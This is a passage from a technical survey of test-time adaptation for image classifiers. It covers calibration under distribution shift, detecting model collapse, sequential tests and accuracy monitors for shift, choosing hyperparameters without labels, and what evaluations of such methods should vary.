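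Correcting the confidence afterwards is difficult because the right correction keeps changing. When Nam and colleagues ran a fixed model through 15 corruptions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fluctuated widely. ECE was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the model erred at different confidence levels in the two sets. Their method, SICL, therefore estimates confidence separately for each image. It randomly changes the means and standard deviations of the first layer's channels, which mostly carry style, and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. This reduced ECE by an average of 13 points compared with conventional calibration methods. A collapsed model would also predict the same class every time, so SICL lowers its confidence estimate when it detects signs of collapse.

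### Warning signs in features and predictions

A rising alignment loss shows that the features have moved, and DA-TTA uses it to detect shifts. But the loss can't distinguish new weather from a new mix of classes, and it misses the repainted vans. A falling loss is even weaker evidence, because the method trains the network to lower it.

If a model assigns most inputs to a few classes, it may have collapsed, or the test data may contain a run of one class, such as cars. OriTTA's memory check avoids this ambiguity. Neither that check nor checking the balance of predicted classes can detect errors that leave the class proportions unchanged, such as equal numbers of cars labelled as trucks and trucks labelled as cars.

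Comparing several models can give an estimate of their accuracy. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Kim, Sun and colleagues, builds on the observation that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data often rises linearly with accuracy on source data. The rate at which pairs of models agree often follows a similar line and can be measured without labels. For unadapted models, though, the pattern does not hold on some shifts, including CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise.

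### Sequential tests

An operator who runs an ordinary statistical test on every batch, at a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, will get about 50 false alarms in 1,000 harmless batches. Sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream runs.

POEM's test works like a betting game. Before deployment, the developers record the entropies of the source model's predictions on unlabelled source images. For each new image, u is the share of those recorded entropies that lie below the current one. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each image by

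1 + ε(u − 0.5)

The test sets the stake ε, between −2 and 2, before u is known. If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5 and the expected multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy can make money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If fog makes the model less certain, so that u is 0.8 for every image, a stake of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 per image, and the wealth passes 100 after 18 images.

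The guarantee assumes the developers know the source entropy distribution exactly, but in practice they estimate it from a sample. This betting rule also responds only to the average of u. If half the images became much more certain and half much less certain, the average could stay at 0.5.

The test detects changes in entropy rather than losses of accuracy. It detected the mildest brightness change in ImageNet-C. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class proportions could trigger unnecessary adaptation. Once POEM makes the entropies match the source's, the wealth stops growing whether or not the predictions are right.

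Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, test for a loss of accuracy directly. Their alarm should sound when the adapted model's average error since the start of the stream exceeds the source model's error on source data by more than a chosen tolerance. Because the true error is unknown, they flag predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. In its simplest form, the bound is

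average error ≥ share flagged in use − share of source images flagged but right

An invented example shows when this works. The source error is 12%, the tolerance is 5 points, and the alarm sounds when the bound exceeds 17%, ignoring sampling error:

| Situation | Flagged | Flagged but right | Wrong but not flagged | True error | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images | 20% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 8% | No alarm |
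| Fog, model often wrong | 45% | 10% | 3% | 38% | 33% | Correct alarm |
| Fog, model unsure but accurate | 45% | 35% | 2% | 12% | 33% | False alarm |
| Two classes exchanged | 20% | 8% | 76% | 88% | 8% | Missed failure |

The bound holds if the share of current images that are flagged but right is no larger than the same share on source data plus the share of current images that are wrong but not flagged. The unsure but accurate model breaks this condition. For classification error, the condition is algebraically the same as the bound, so the guarantee assumes something about errors the operator can't see. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition requires labels. In their checks, it held for adapted models at nearly every step, with slight violations early in some streams.

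If that condition holds and the images are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the level the operator chooses, which was 20% in the experiments. The guarantee does not limit missed failures. A class-correlated stream also violates the independence assumption. The method needs 1,000 labelled source images during use, because it passes them through each updated model to reset the confidence threshold.

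The alarm went off within 25 steps on severe Gaussian noise for every adaptation method tested, and it did not go off on clean ImageNet images. It also detected a deliberate collapse, in which a very high learning rate made Tent assign every image to one class. Resetting the threshold probably made this detection possible, because a collapsed model is also confidently wrong on the labelled source images. With methods that adapt only the classifier head, such as T3A, low confidence was a poor indicator of error, and the alarm failed under severe shifts. Flagging images by their distance from the nearest class prototype worked better.

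Averaging over the whole stream also delays detection. Suppose a model's error is 10% for 900 batches and then jumps to 50%. Even with every label available, its average error would take another 191 batches to pass 17%. A monitor for a camera that runs for months would need to restart its average regularly or use a shorter window.

### Choosing settings without labels

Whether adaptation helps can depend on the learning rate and the strength of the pull towards the source. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise ranged from 14.5% to 73.7% as its learning rate and number of updates per batch varied.

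Zhao, Liu and colleagues also used true labels to choose the best number of updates for each batch. Accuracy improved on the first few batches but soon fell, because the updates that suited one batch left the model at a worse starting point for the next. A good setting must therefore suit the whole stream. Adding EATA's weight penalty or CoTTA's random restoration reduced the damage but made accuracy more sensitive to the other settings, and they found no principle for choosing how strong the restraint should be.

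Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much accuracy an operator loses by choosing settings without target labels. They ran each method with 8 or 16 combinations of settings and picked one by several criteria. Source accuracy is the adapted model's accuracy on source images, and consistency is how far predictions stay the same on altered copies of an image. These are the resulting accuracies on ImageNet-C, in percent, where the unadapted model scores 18.0:

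| Method | Source accuracy | Best on another benchmark | Lowest entropy | Consistency | 100 target labels | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 28.0 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 29.8 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| EATA | 28.9 | 14.6 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| SAR | 27.1 | 28.7 | 8.4 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| RMT, without source replay | 28.8 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 3.9 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
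| MEMO | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 25.0 |

Entropy is a poor criterion for judging methods that minimise it, because it favours collapsed models. Consistency fails in the same way for AdaContrast, which trains on it. A criterion that the method doesn't train on is safer, but no label-free criterion works well for every method. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical image segmentation, also describes entropy and consistency as unstable across hospitals.

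EATA is the most relevant case for choosing how strongly to pull a model towards its source, because its search included weight-penalty strengths from 1 to 5,000. It has the highest accuracy when all labels are available for choosing settings, but loses 7 points with the best label-free criterion and 21 with settings from another benchmark. The search also varied EATA's image filters, so the penalty may account for only part of the loss. Selecting models by source accuracy reliably excludes collapsed ones, but it favours strong pulls, since a model that never changes keeps all its source accuracy.

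The choice of settings affects accuracy more on longer streams. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings taken from another benchmark and 60.4% with the best settings. The comparison should also include the unadapted model, because on DomainNet-126 it reached 54.7%, while Tent reached 52.2% with its best settings.

A few labels help more than any of the label-free criteria. With 100 labelled target images, most choices came within about a point of the best, though EATA still lost 3.7 points. At 60% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labels has a standard error of about five points, which is still small enough to reject a collapsed model. The labelled images have to include some from late in the stream to reveal a collapse that develops slowly.

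Researchers can avoid tuning on their test data by choosing settings on separate corruptions, as *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommended. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), an audit of methods that choose among altered copies of an image, divides the data into five parts and scores each part with settings chosen on the other four. It also reports the best result that any choice could have achieved, so readers can compare a small gain with the largest possible one. For continual adaptation, the parts should be whole streams, because each prediction depends on the images before it.

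### What an evaluation should vary

Stream length is the first thing to consider, because collapse and the harm from bad settings may appear only after many updates. Image order also matters. Jhawar and Wang built 675 test conditions from CIFAR-100-C, including pairs with the same images in shuffled and class-correlated order, and found that reordering alone could change which method was best. Summaries of successive windows could predict this change, unlike summaries that ignored order, but their advantage sometimes disappeared on other kinds of stream.

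Class correlation also needs a separate test on uncorrupted data, because corruption could hide the harm. On clean CIFAR-10 images with strongly skewed batches, Zhao, Liu and colleagues measured error rates of 7.8% for the unadapted model and 76.3% for Tent.

Batch size determines how large a shift has to be before correcting it is worthwhile. Jhawar and Wang analyse a model that estimates a shift from the mean of n images and subtracts it. For two equally common classes centred on −μ and +μ with standard deviation σ, they prove that the correction helps only when the shift exceeds a critical size, which for large n is approximately

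√(μ² + σ²) / √n

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the critical shift is about 0.28 for batches of 16 and 0.14 for batches of 64. A method that helps with large batches can therefore do harm with small ones under the same mild fog.

Repeated runs with different random seeds matter most for detecting rare collapses. If a method collapses in a third of its runs, as ReCAP did in OriTTA's 100-run fog test, there is a 30% chance that three runs will show no collapse. At the usual 95% confidence level, a method that doesn't collapse in three runs could still have a collapse rate as high as 63%, and a hundred runs without a collapse lower that limit to 3%.

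Compute affects accuracy too, because a camera doesn't wait for the model to finish updating. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* simulates a stream that arrives at the speed of the unadapted model. While a method is busy updating, the batches that arrive get predictions but can't contribute to adaptation. These are error rates on ImageNet-C with restarts, in percent:

| Method | Stream waits | Stream doesn't wait |
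|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics blended with source statistics | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| TTAC's cluster matching, without its queue | 59.0 | 66.5 |

TTAC adapts to only one batch in twelve, and its lead over blended statistics shrinks from 7.7 points to 0.2. The amount of computation it needs is due to this implementation, so an alignment loss that takes less computation could keep more of that lead.

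The penalty is larger if the system has no spare model to handle the batches it would otherwise miss. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) counts those batches as failures, so a method that processes half the stream has to double the unadapted model's accuracy to match it overall. The paper also tests streams where late predictions lose value gradually and deployments with a fixed budget for adaptation. The method that won most often without time limits lost in 211 of 240 timed comparisons.
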